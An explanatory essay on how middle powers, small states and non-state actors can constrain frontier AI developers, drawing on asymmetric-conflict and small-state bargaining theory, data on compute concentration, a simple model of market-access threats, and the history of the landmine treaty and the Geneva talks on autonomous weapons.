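# How weaker states and organisations can constrain frontier AI developers

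## Who counts as weak, and what theory says the weak can do

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Only a handful exist, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China. Training such models takes vast amounts of compute (specialised chips and the data centres that house them), which few organisations can afford. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, counts forty notable models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe.

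Most governments and nearly all other organisations are weaker actors in the sense that they can neither build frontier AI models nor, on their own, compel a developer that does. They still have reasons to care what developers do, since a model trained in California can help a fraudster in Nairobi. Scholars of strategy and diplomacy have studied for more than half a century how the weaker side in a contest can get its way. Much of that work began with guerrilla wars, so applying it to software companies needs some care.

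### The weaker actors

A middle power is a state that hosts no frontier developer but has a market, an industry or diplomatic weight that others must take into account. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts a state as hosting a frontier developer if a company headquartered there has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold for a frontier model in California's Senate Bill 53 (2025). France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere train general-purpose models, but outside estimates put their compute below that threshold, so both countries count as middle powers. Britain is also on the list; Google DeepMind is headquartered in London but has an American parent.

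The second half, about weight, is much looser. Schwab and colleagues include Kenya, Nigeria and Peru, partly because Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the sample. A University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025) names Britain, France and South Korea as middle powers and puts a class of "follower states" beneath them. The Council on Foreign Relations adds the Gulf states and the European Union. The most useful test is probably whether a developer would notice losing the country's market and industry. If it would not, the country is a small state for the purpose of dealing with AI companies, and it is too small to matter to them unless it acts with others.

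Scholars of small states have usually defined them by population instead. Thorhallsson and Steinsson (2017), in *Small State Foreign Policy*, report that most academic definitions set the upper limit at 10 or 15 million inhabitants, and that more than half the members of the United Nations have fewer than 10 million. They consider population a somewhat outdated measure, and Taiwan's role in AI supports their view. Taiwan has about 23 million people, but its chip industry has a higher stock market value than that of any other jurisdiction Schwab and colleagues examined.

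Even with a strong chip industry, a small state still has the disadvantages of being small. Small states have few diplomats, so each negotiation takes up a larger share of their staff, and they lack the money for side payments that might buy another delegation's vote. The extreme case in Thorhallsson and Steinsson's survey is newly independent Tuvalu, where only two of the Tuvaluans working in the country had university degrees. Such a government would probably be unable to assess a developer's safety claims. Small states' interests also vary so much that they do not form natural coalitions with one another, except on matters where size itself is the issue, such as voting rules in international organisations.

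The weak also include non-state actors such as international organisations, campaign groups, trade unions, universities, professional associations, investors, and the developers' own staff. None can pass a law and few get a vote in treaty talks, but they can sue, publish, or refuse to work or buy. Some can do so inside the United States, where a foreign ministry can only make diplomatic representations.

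### Two targets and three levers

Anyone trying to constrain frontier AI can put pressure on the company or on the government that hosts it. A company answers to customers, investors and courts, while a host government answers to voters or a ruling party and has allies it wants to keep. But pressure on one often affects the other. If a foreign regulator fines an American developer, the developer might complain to Washington, and Washington might threaten tariffs, which would draw the regulator's country into a dispute with a superpower. Similarly, a government that wants to keep its access to a model may have to persuade the American officials who control exports, even if the company is willing to sell.

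Chatham House, the British institute for international affairs, suggests that countries negotiate formal partnerships with frontier companies, exchanging some specialised capability for guaranteed long-term access to models or compute. It also argues that for many middle powers the most coherent strategy is deliberate alignment with the United States or China. Anton Leicht, whose sceptical case Schwab and colleagues set out, thinks the US government is almost impossible to influence, because it treats sovereignty over its AI development as a strategic imperative and international instruments cannot bind it. He thinks middle powers should concentrate on how people deploy the models. The survey by Schwab and colleagues gives his view some support, since only 22 percent of the provisions they found are in binding law, and no jurisdiction in their sample outside the European Union legally requires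 model developers to have their models evaluated.

A lever is a way for a weaker actor to change what a stronger one does. The three most important levers are forming coalitions, causing delay and setting norms.

In a coalition, weaker parties pool votes, markets or assets so that the stronger side has to deal with the group. The Nordic countries routinely do this at the United Nations, where they agree on one statement and one ambassador reads it for all of them.

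Delay means any act that postpones a stronger actor's training, construction, release or decision. Diplomats have long delayed decisions by saying they cannot accept a paragraph without instructions from their capitals. Under a consensus rule, any one participant can block a decision, so this objection postpones the paragraph until the next session. Strong actors also use delay, often with more staff to do it.

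Norm-setting means establishing a shared standard of proper conduct, whether or not it is law. Its most modest form is what diplomats call agreed language. Delegations copy a phrase from one General Assembly resolution into later ones until objecting to it seems odd.

### Why strong sides lose wars

The modern theory of asymmetric conflict, meaning conflict between sides of very unequal power, grew out of the wars in Algeria and Vietnam. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, asked how France and the United States had lost to opponents who could never have invaded them. His answer starts with the stakes, which were total for the insurgents, who faced occupation, but limited for the outside power, whose survival was never in question. A limited war has to compete with a government's other uses for its money and young men.

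That competition opens a second front inside the strong country. Casualties and expense in the field affect the outcome only once they cause political damage at home. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954 the Vietminh defeated only 3 percent of the French forces in Indochina, but the battle left the French government politically unable to send more troops. Even at the 1968 peak, less than a quarter of one percent of the American population was in Vietnam. The United States had enormous reserves, but no president could have mobilised them. Mack quotes Henry Kissinger's remark that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose." The weaker side therefore has to avoid defeat and keep the political damage growing, but it does not have to win battles.

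Mack argued that the mechanism could also operate in closed regimes, where the same dispute over resources takes place within the ruling elite, as it did in Portugal over its African wars. But he listed Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 among the cases where a closed regime had crushed its opponents. Those cases are a serious reason for caution about any strategy that relies on creating political opposition in Beijing.

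In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) tested Mack's idea on wars from 1800 to 1998, using Correlates of War, a standard academic database. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the strong side's figure because great powers have commitments elsewhere. He kept the wars in which the halved figure was still at least five times the weak side's. The weak side won nearly 30 percent of them, and it won more often as time went on. Mack's theory has trouble explaining this trend, because if the gap in power determines how much each side cares, the same gap should have produced similar results in 1850 and 1950.

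Arreguín-Toft explains the outcomes of these wars by the strategies each side chooses. A direct approach attacks the enemy's armed forces, and so its capacity to fight, while an indirect approach attacks its will. The weak use the indirect approach when they wage guerrilla war, and the strong use it when they resort to what Arreguín-Toft calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, in which he includes bombing campaigns against civilians. When both sides take the same approach, the stronger side can use its full advantage and the war ends quickly. When the approaches differ, the war drags on, and in these conflicts, Arreguín-Toft writes, "delay favors the weak." Leaders who promised a quick victory must then escalate or look incompetent, and the domestic pressures Mack describes begin to take effect.

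| Type of war | Who usually won | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Same approach on both sides | Strong side, 76 percent | 2.69 years |
| Opposite approaches | Weak side, 63 percent | 4.86 years |

The correlation is statistically significant, but the second row rests on very few wars. Arreguín-Toft's figures for each half-century imply about 22 opposite-approach wars out of 170, so the 63 percent represents roughly fourteen victories for the weak. By the same arithmetic, the weak won some thirty-five same-approach wars, because there were many more of them. He also counts stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong. Vietnam, his main case study, appears in his appendix as a same-approach war, although the text says he coded it as opposite-approach. He acknowledges that material power alone explains most outcomes since 1800.

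Indirect resistance also has drawbacks. Guerrillas need a sanctuary and a population willing to feed and hide them, and while they fight, they leave their farms, towns and families under the enemy's control. Arreguín-Toft treats this as a limit on the strategy, because the losses can outweigh the gains against an opponent who shows no restraint.

### Power over one issue

States mostly deal with one another by bargaining, so the literature on small states is more useful here than the literature on war. Robert Keohane's review article *Lilliputians' Dilemmas* (1969) proposed classifying states by how much influence their leaders believe they can have on the international system, rather than by territory or troops. Leaders of small states know that they cannot change the system alone, but some can still affect it through alliances and international organisations. Keohane compared these states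 to the Lilliputians, who might tie Gulliver down or induce him to fight for them. An alliance gives a small member a claim on the large member's attention and sometimes a way to restrain it.

Scholars disagree about whether weak states use alliances to resist the strong. Thorhallsson and Steinsson describe one camp, including Stephen Walt, that expects the weakest states to bandwagon, or align with the most powerful actor available, because they would add too little to an opposing coalition to change the result. Eric Labs and others reply that bandwagoning is rare and that small states resist powerful aggressors about as readily as large ones do. A government faces the same choice when it decides whether to sign up with an American AI company or join a group of neighbouring states.

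*Small States, Great Power?* distinguishes three sources of a small state's influence. Derivative power comes from a relationship with a great power, as in the alliances Keohane described. Collective power comes from building coalitions, often through institutions. Particular-intrinsic power comes from an asset the state itself has, such as a port or a mineral deposit.

William Mark Habeeb's *Power and Tactics in International Negotiation* (1988) explains why one asset can be enough. Habeeb distinguished a state's aggregate power, the total of everything it could draw on, from its issue-specific power, its position in a particular dispute. Issue-specific power has three components. Alternatives are what each side can fall back on if they reach no bargain, which economists call outside options. Commitment is how badly each side wants its preferred result. Control is how far a side can bring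 about its preferred result without the other's consent.

Iceland's fishing disputes with Britain, the Cod Wars, were one of his cases. Britain had the Royal Navy and some 250 times as many people. But Iceland depended on fishing, its coastguard could cut British trawlers' nets, and it hosted a base that NATO did not want to lose. In 1976 Britain accepted Iceland's 200-mile fishing limit, although anyone comparing the two countries' aggregate power would have expected Britain to win.

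A state can do this on only a few issues at a time, because assigning its best people to AI leaves fewer for fisheries and other matters. Thorhallsson and Steinsson find that influential small states concentrate on the few issues most important to them. They also find that small foreign services have some compensating advantages, including informality and diplomats who are free to improvise.

### How a norm spreads

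Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's "International Norm Dynamics and Political Change" (1998) is the usual starting point for the third lever. They describe three stages in the life cycle of a norm. First, "norm entrepreneurs", who may be campaigners, lawyers or officials and generally work through an organisation, try to persuade governments that a practice is wrong or a duty is owed. If enough governments agree, the norm reaches a tipping point and "cascades", meaning that other states adopt it with little pressure at home because they want to look legitimate and dislike standing apart from their peers. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it, as most of the world has with votes for women.

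Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point for a new norm at about a third of the states in the system, which today would be some 64 members of the United Nations. The landmine treaty of 1997 was one of their examples. The figure is a rule of thumb drawn from a small number of successful campaigns. They also said that it matters which states adopt the norm, a condition that people quoting the figure tend to leave out. Some states are critical because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. A country that neither made nor used landmines, for example, was not critical to banning them.

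The critical states for a norm about training frontier models are the United States and China, and a hundred and fifty other governments could adopt it without changing any training run. For a norm about what hospitals or armies may buy, the critical actors are the buyers, who are found all over the world.

### Soft balancing and the case against it

In older studies of international politics, balancing means arming or forming military alliances against the leading power. After the Soviet Union collapsed, hardly any states did this against the United States. Robert Pape, in "Soft Balancing against the United States" (2005), and T. V. Paul, in "Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy" (2005), argued that other states were instead resisting with diplomacy, international institutions and economic measures. Their main example was the run-up to the invasion of Iraq, when France, Germany and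 Russia tried to stop the Security Council from authorising the war and Turkey's parliament refused passage to American ground troops. Pape argued that such measures can delay a superpower's plans and make them more expensive even if nobody can defeat it. Paul added that they suit states that still depend on the leading power for trade and security, because soft measures are less likely to provoke retaliation.

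Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth replied to them in the same journal issue, in "Hard Times for Soft Balancing" (2005). They pointed out that states often oppose one another's policies for economic gain, for regional security, because they think the policy is unwise, or because their voters oppose it. For example, Germany's chancellor faced an election in 2002, and most Turks opposed the Iraq war. If such motives explain the opposition, the concept of "balancing" adds nothing to that of ordinary bargaining. Showing that it does would require evidence that a government resisted a policy because of American power itself, and would have accepted the same policy from a less powerful state.

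The critics have the stronger case about motive. A government engaged in ordinary bargaining stops once it gets what it wants on the disputed point, while one that is balancing continues for as long as the gap in power lasts. A European privacy complaint against a chatbot is almost certainly ordinary bargaining, and a company that mistook it for balancing would miss a chance to settle. Whichever term applies, the results in Iraq are discouraging. Months of diplomacy denied the United States a northern front and the Security Council's approval, but the invasion went ahead in March 2003.

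### Where companies differ from armies

Arreguín-Toft suggests in a footnote that similar dynamics may apply to trade wars and labour disputes. A labour dispute is perhaps the closest analogy to a dispute with an AI company, since both sides need each other afterwards. But several parts of the war theory do not carry over.

Mack's argument depends on the stronger side caring less about the outcome than the weaker side. Frontier developers' models are their whole business, or the part on which their investors have staked most, and their host governments increasingly describe AI as a matter of national survival. Many weaker states have only a diffuse interest in what happens in a foreign data centre, and far more pressing concerns. The unequal stakes may therefore favour the developers. Arreguín-Toft warned that a state's power is a poor guide to its resolve, and that a strong state can persuade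 itself that a distant contest is vital.

Most governments also want the AI companies to stay, on better terms, whereas the Algerians wanted the French out and gained from every move towards withdrawal. A developer can therefore put pressure on a country by threatening to withhold its product. The theory of guerrilla war does not prepare the weaker side for an opponent that can win by leaving.

Delay hurt the strong side in the wars Arreguín-Toft studied because its leaders had promised a quick victory. But an AI developer can keep training models throughout a two-year negotiation over treaty text, so slow talks do it little harm and may help it. Delay helps the weaker side only when it holds up something the developer is waiting for, such as a building permit, a shipment of chips or approval to release a model.

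Population multiplied by soldiers can't measure the strength of a company, which has neither citizens nor an army, so comparisons with developers need a different measure. Frontier developers differ from everyone else mostly in how much compute they have, and some of the weaker states own indispensable parts of the compute supply chain.

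## How concentrated computing power changes a weaker actor's position

Analysts count computing power by where the chips are, who owns them or who uses them, and each method can give a different result for the same chip. A chip may sit in a Malaysian data centre, belong to a cloud company that rents it out, and be used by a developer in Beijing to train a model. Malaysia can inspect the data centre, the cloud company can end the lease, and the US government can stop the next shipment of chips.

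### Where the chips are, and who owns and uses them

The United States has far more AI computing power within its borders than any other country. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, used customs records to estimate where AI chips have gone since 2022. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 percent of the computing power in the United States, about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself, and some 18 percent everywhere else. The American share is growing. According to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that summarised the same research, the United States received 60 to 63 percent of new computing power in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

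Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone had about a quarter, and all Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and anything that Chinese companies rent abroad. Both matter. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute. (The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip that analysts use as a unit, converting other chips according to their peak speed.)

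OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI divisions of Google and Meta) probably used less than half between them. The estimates are tentative because Google and Meta do not publish how they divide their chips between frontier models and older businesses such as advertising.

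Training and everyday use are also distributed differently across countries. A chart by Dror Poleg, based on Epoch's database of notable models, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models. But running finished models for users, known as inference, can take more chips than training them. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated in April 2026 that China needed at least 431,000 H100-equivalents for inference and 128,000 for training, though its author acknowledges a good deal of guesswork.

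Inference also takes place in more countries than training does. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, sorts countries by the public cloud data centres on their territory. "Compute North" countries have chips suited to training, "Compute South" countries have chips better suited to inference, and "Compute Deserts" have neither. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a later Oxford count of 33 countries with AI compute, of which 24 could train models and nine could only run them. Brazil was the only one in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa.

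The Oxford team counted 132 clusters of AI data centres, or hubs. The European Union had 27 and the United States 26, but these counts ignore the hubs' size. American companies operate 87 of the hubs, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*, so they run at least 61 of the 106 hubs outside the United States. A country can host a large data centre and have little say over what runs in it.

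### The frontier premium

A country bargaining over access to a frontier model needs to know how much it would lose by using something cheaper. Three researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American foreign-policy institute, call that loss the frontier premium. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) defines it as the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives. The paper combines this premium with the speed of frontier progress to produce four scenarios.

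In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the premium is large. One company or a small group builds systems that others cannot copy, partly because performance depends on enormous amounts of compute. The developers have also learned to prevent distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. The US government has the incentive and the capacity to restrict foreign access, as it briefly did in June 2026. Winter-Levy and his co-authors suggest that the best option for some middle powers is to hold a position in the supply chain that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off.

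The names of the other scenarios suggest how each combines the pace of progress with the size of the premium. "Tiered Access" presumably has a large premium but slow progress, which would give governments time to negotiate over who gets which model. "Transform or Die" would combine fast progress with a small premium, so nearly everyone could get a capable model, and the countries slowest to reorganise around it would suffer. "Adopt for Advantage" would have slow progress and a small premium, so a country would gain mostly by using ordinary models.

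A threat to shut a developer out of a market should work best when the premium is small, because the country can replace what it loses. In Chokepoint World the same threat is barely credible. The Carnegie researchers warn that their two variables are not fully independent, since heavy spending on compute may both speed up progress and favour the leader. If so, the scenario in which the market threat is weakest is also one of the more likely ones. They consider supply-chain leverage valuable in almost every scenario, but a country that lacks it will struggle to acquire it. Chatham House adds that finding a niche in the supply chain takes large investments and good information about where frontier capabilities are heading.

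The latest estimate of the premium, measured in time, is about six and a half months. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, by the American careers and research charity 80,000 Hours, reports that across dozens of tests the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did that much earlier. Most Chinese companies publish their best models' weights, so the figure is a reasonable proxy for how far open-weight models trail. It understates their lag when the best Chinese model is closed.

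Other estimates are lower. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two to three months. Chinese models were also among the most heavily used on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, though their price explains much of that popularity. The premium probably varies by task too. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a difference of only 2.7 percent in users' ratings in March 2026, but also a joint American and British assessment that found Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, well below the newest American models in cyber capabilities. A government therefore has a good alternative to frontier models for drafting letters, but may not have one for cyber defence.

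The alternative of switching to open-weight models also depends on decisions by American and Chinese developers. Heffernan reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that America's roughly sixteenfold advantage in training compute would by itself imply a lead of about 13 months. Distillation from American models closes about half of that gap. If American developers learned to prevent distillation, the open-weight lag could therefore double, and countries' threat to switch to open models would be much weaker. The threat would also be much weaker if Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, and a coalition of middle powers can do little to prevent either change.

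### When a developer gives way

PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr for India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to set safety requirements for access to their combined markets. Developers would have to accept pre-deployment testing and independent audits.

A developer facing such a demand can refuse, and lose the revenue it earns in those markets (R). Or it can comply, and pay for the tests, audits and changes to its models (C). Complying may also take time, during which rivals win business that the developer would otherwise have had (G, for their gain). If it cares only about money, it gives way when

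R > C + G

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has $100 billion in annual revenue. Complying would cost it $5 billion, and it would lose another $10 billion of business to rivals while waiting for its test results. The developer should then give way to any group of countries that accounts for more than $15 billion of its revenue.

| Who makes the demand | Revenue at risk | Cost of complying plus rivals' gains | Developer's better choice |
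|---|---|---|---|
| One state with 2% of revenue | $2 billion | $15 billion | Refuse |
| A bloc with 25% | $25 billion | $15 billion | Comply |
| The bloc after its largest member, with 15%, defects | $10 billion | $15 billion | Refuse |

The developer would benefit if the largest member defected. Complying with the full bloc's demand would cost it $15 billion, whereas being shut out by the remaining members would cost $10 billion. It would therefore gain by offering the largest member anything less than $5 billion in cheap access or new data centres. If the others would drop the demand once they saw that it could not succeed, the defection is worth the full $15 billion to the developer. The largest member also knows that the scheme would fail without it, so it is well placed to ask both sides for more.

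The bloc can protect itself by applying the rule to every developer at once. Rivals gain $10 billion in the example only because they keep selling while one company waits. If they have to wait too, their gain might fall to $2 billion and the total cost of complying to $7 billion. The remaining members would then have enough combined revenue to win without their largest partner. A rule aimed at one unpopular company is likely to be much harder to enforce than the same rule applied to every developer.

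Lost revenue overstates the developer's loss, however, because serving customers takes chips. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, says chip production limits how fast companies can add compute. During a shortage, a developer that leaves a market can use the freed chips to serve customers elsewhere. If it could replace half of the lost revenue this way, its loss from leaving the full bloc would fall from $25 billion to $12.5 billion, and even the full bloc's threat would fail. Market threats should therefore work better when chips are plentiful.

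The developer must also believe that the bloc will act. If it puts the chance at 40 percent, its expected loss from a threat to $25 billion of revenue is only $10 billion. The developer also knows that the bloc's own companies and hospitals would lose the frontier premium if they went without the model. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* argues that middle powers such as India, France and Japan could make their threat credible by building joint capabilities and preparing to switch to open-weight models. Because those models lag by six and a half months, this seems plausible for most commercial uses.

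G depends on what the bloc asks for. An audit may cost a developer a few billion dollars, but a developer that halts training for a year could lose its place at the frontier, in which case G might exceed the revenue of any bloc that weaker states could assemble. The condition also assumes that the developer is free to choose. The calculation changes for both the developer and the bloc if the developer's host government forbids it to comply or threatens the bloc with tariffs.

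### What a year of delay is worth

METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model can complete half the time. If that length of time doubles every four months, which is close to several estimates made in 2026, it grows eightfold in a year. If today's best model can do tasks that take a person an hour, next year's would be able to do tasks that take a full working day.

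A five-year negotiation spans fifteen doublings, which multiply the task length by 32,768, so the one-hour task becomes about sixteen years of full-time work. Five years is not unusually long for a treaty negotiation, and a treaty that defined dangerous models by what they could do when talks opened would be badly out of date before anyone signed it. Leicht and Singer (2026) observe in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with the pace of AI capabilities.

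By the same arithmetic, delaying AI development for a year amounts to three doublings, but only if the delay applies to everyone. If a regulator stopped all the American developers and Chinese ones carried on, the Chinese would reach the level of today's American models in about six and a half months, or 1.6 doublings. If it stopped only one American company, the others might match that company's model within weeks. A company that cannot release a model can usually keep training its successor, so the public may get a larger jump in capability when the delay ends. Even a short delay can help if the weaker side uses it, for example to fix hospital software before criminals get a model that is good at finding flaws.

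The arithmetic is only as reliable as the measure it uses. A model that succeeds half the time is of little use for work in which failure is expensive. The test tasks come largely from software and have clear instructions and checkable answers, unlike most work in a ministry or a factory. Nobody has timed a sixteen-year task, and test suites contain few tasks long enough to measure the strongest models, because someone has to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one.

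Small errors in the doubling time also greatly change the five-year forecast. If the length doubled every seven months instead of every four, it would grow about 380-fold instead of 33,000-fold, though even the slower growth would outpace most treaties.

Computing capacity is a slower-moving measure of AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the total computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. At that rate, the quarterly figure grows about 2.5-fold in a year and roughly a hundredfold in five years. This growth may slow. Epoch AI expects total spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, and considers it unlikely that the leading developers can keep quadrupling their compute every year once they have absorbed most of the world's supply. For a diplomat deciding how long a negotiation can take, the hardware figures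 are probably the safer guide because they count physical goods, though they miss improvements from better methods.

### What concentration should do to each lever

The concentration of compute gives coalitions one clear advantage, because they need to bind only a few parties. Two countries host more than 80 percent of the compute, and five companies own 71 percent of it. An agreement among them to limit training would cover most of the compute, while one among the other 190 governments would cover very little. Weaker states should therefore get results when they control a market or a component that developers cannot easily replace, and fail when they have only votes. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can preserve meaningful technological agency. If bargaining power does depend on controlling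 a market or component, the largest member of such a group should be the first to leave.

Concentration should also make promises easier to check, at least at the largest sites. OpenAI's rented data centres had a power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, roughly that of two nuclear reactors, and buildings that use so much electricity are hard to hide. Outsiders should be able to monitor a named site long before they can monitor a country's total computing power. The map of large data centres described in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* still covers only a minority of global AI compute, and Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled into China runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, which is far too wide a range to verify a treaty limit.

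Delaying construction should hurt developers more as spare compute runs out. For now, a developer that cannot open one data centre can rent another, as Anthropic did when it took over all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. That option may not last. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's compute and expand a third faster than everyone else. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. There would then be little left to rent, and a blocked permit or late shipment would set a developer back far more than it does today. Slow treaty talks, however, should still do developers little harm.

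The same concentration also makes weaker actors more dependent. Gupta (2026) argues in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* that every option leaves middle powers exposed to some degree. Aligning with one superpower ties them to its priorities, buying from several suppliers still means buying from one or two countries, and building their own systems requires foreign chips. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* expects the gap between middle and great powers to grow, but it also expects the leading powers to keep depending on others for some resources. Governments will therefore probably become more reluctant to confront developers as they use AI in more public services, unless they own something the developers need.

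Host governments should gain the most. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on rented compute, which ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes. Anyone supplying chips to a data centre abroad needs an American licence if the centre gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Brazil and four South-East Asian countries, but exempts buyers headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports the shipments monthly. An American cloud company can thus equip a data centre in Brazil more easily than a Brazilian company can. Few other governments could have written such a rule, though ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it.

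Washington and Beijing also use access to AI to recruit partners. Kazakhstan joined both the American-led Pax Silica, a group concerned with AI supply chains, and China's World AI Cooperation Organisation within about three weeks in the summer of 2026. Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* reports a US State Department warning that countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica while they engage substantively in rival initiatives. If such warnings work, the governments of countries where AI developers are based should be able to break up coalitions that no single developer could afford to buy off.

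For norms, the critical states are again the United States and China if a standard concerns training, and the buyers if it concerns use. The nine countries in the Oxford count that can run models but not train them are also critical for standards on use, because they can set conditions for the data centres on their territory. Standards for use should therefore spread further and change more behaviour than standards for training, even when training standards attract more signatures.

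## Smaller states and the talks on autonomous weapons

Governments that cannot build frontier models have spent longer on rules for autonomous weapons than on almost any other rules for AI. Talks began in Geneva in 2014, under a treaty whose members decide by consensus, and still have not produced a binding agreement. States that want one often cite the campaign against landmines in the 1990s, when the consensus rule also blocked a ban and middle powers negotiated one outside the treaty.

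### The landmine treaty of 1997

An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on or touches it, and it can kill civilians decades after it was laid. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, already had rules on mines, and its members met in 1995 and 1996 to strengthen them. Because any member could block an agreement, they agreed only on limits, such as requiring mines to be detectable, and gave themselves up to nine years to comply with some of them.

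In October 1996 Canada hosted a conference of about fifty governments that favoured a ban on landmines. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of charities and activists, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also attended. At the end the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the diplomats by inviting them back to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. Austria wrote the drafts, and a core group that included Norway, Belgium, South Africa and Mexico recruited other states. Only governments that had already endorsed a total ban could take full part in the final talks in Oslo, where the rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote.

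The United States joined the talks late and asked for an exception for Korea, another for mines packed together with anti-tank mines, and permission to delay some of its duties for nine years. The other delegations refused, and the United States withdrew. Under a consensus rule, it could have blocked the treaty until it got its exceptions. That December 122 governments signed the treaty, and more than 160 eventually joined, including nearly all of NATO. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and both Koreas stayed out.

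Some states that stayed out of the mine ban treaty changed their conduct anyway. The United States has hardly used anti-personnel mines since the Gulf War of 1991, and legal trade in them almost stopped. Landmine Monitor, the campaign's annual survey, recorded more than 9,000 deaths and injuries from mines and other explosive remnants in 1999 and about 3,500 in 2013. In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), the political scientist Adam Bower argues that the treaty created expectations that influenced even governments that rejected it.

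It is difficult to say how much of this the treaty caused. Congress had banned American exports of the mines in 1992, five years before the Ottawa treaty, and the American army has little use for them because it fights mostly abroad with air superiority. Armies with more use for them were less restrained. Myanmar's forces kept laying mines throughout the period, and Russia has laid them on a huge scale in Ukraine since 2022. In November 2024 the United States agreed to supply them to Ukraine, which is a party to the treaty. Landmine Monitor's casualty count for 2024 was back above 6,000.

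Five NATO members on the alliance's eastern side then left the mine ban treaty, each six months after giving notice. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. The Polish and Baltic defence ministers had explained in March 2025 that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. Finland, which has a land border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, had destroyed about a million mines after joining the treaty in 2012. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not provide for suspension.

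The treaty still has about 160 members, so it has lost only a small share of them. But it had denied the Baltic states a weapon that their much stronger neighbour was free to use. They lost little by accepting this while an invasion seemed unlikely. Any state near a large army has to expect the same problem from a ban on autonomous weapons. In March 2026, ThePrint mentioned the withdrawals as part of the difficult setting for the Geneva talks.

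### What the Geneva talks would restrict

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Once someone activates it, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a stored description of a target. Its operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous in this sense if a person decides when to fire. Some autonomous weapons contain no AI.

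The CCW's members gave the subject to a group of governmental experts open to all of them. The group's draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A system must do all three without intervention to be covered, so a weapon is probably outside the definition if software picks out a building and an officer approves the strike after looking at the screen for a few seconds.

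Supporters of a treaty mostly want two tiers of rules, with a ban on some autonomous weapons and restrictions on the rest. The ICRC would ban weapons whose effects users cannot predict and weapons that directly target people. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, would ban weapons that target people and weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control. The draft calls for "context appropriate human judgment and control", which accommodates both the campaigners' term, "control", and the Pentagon's older phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment".

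The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. Anyone who uses them must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Some governments consider these rules sufficient. Those that want new law reply that a commander cannot judge whether an attack is proportionate without knowing what the weapon will attack.

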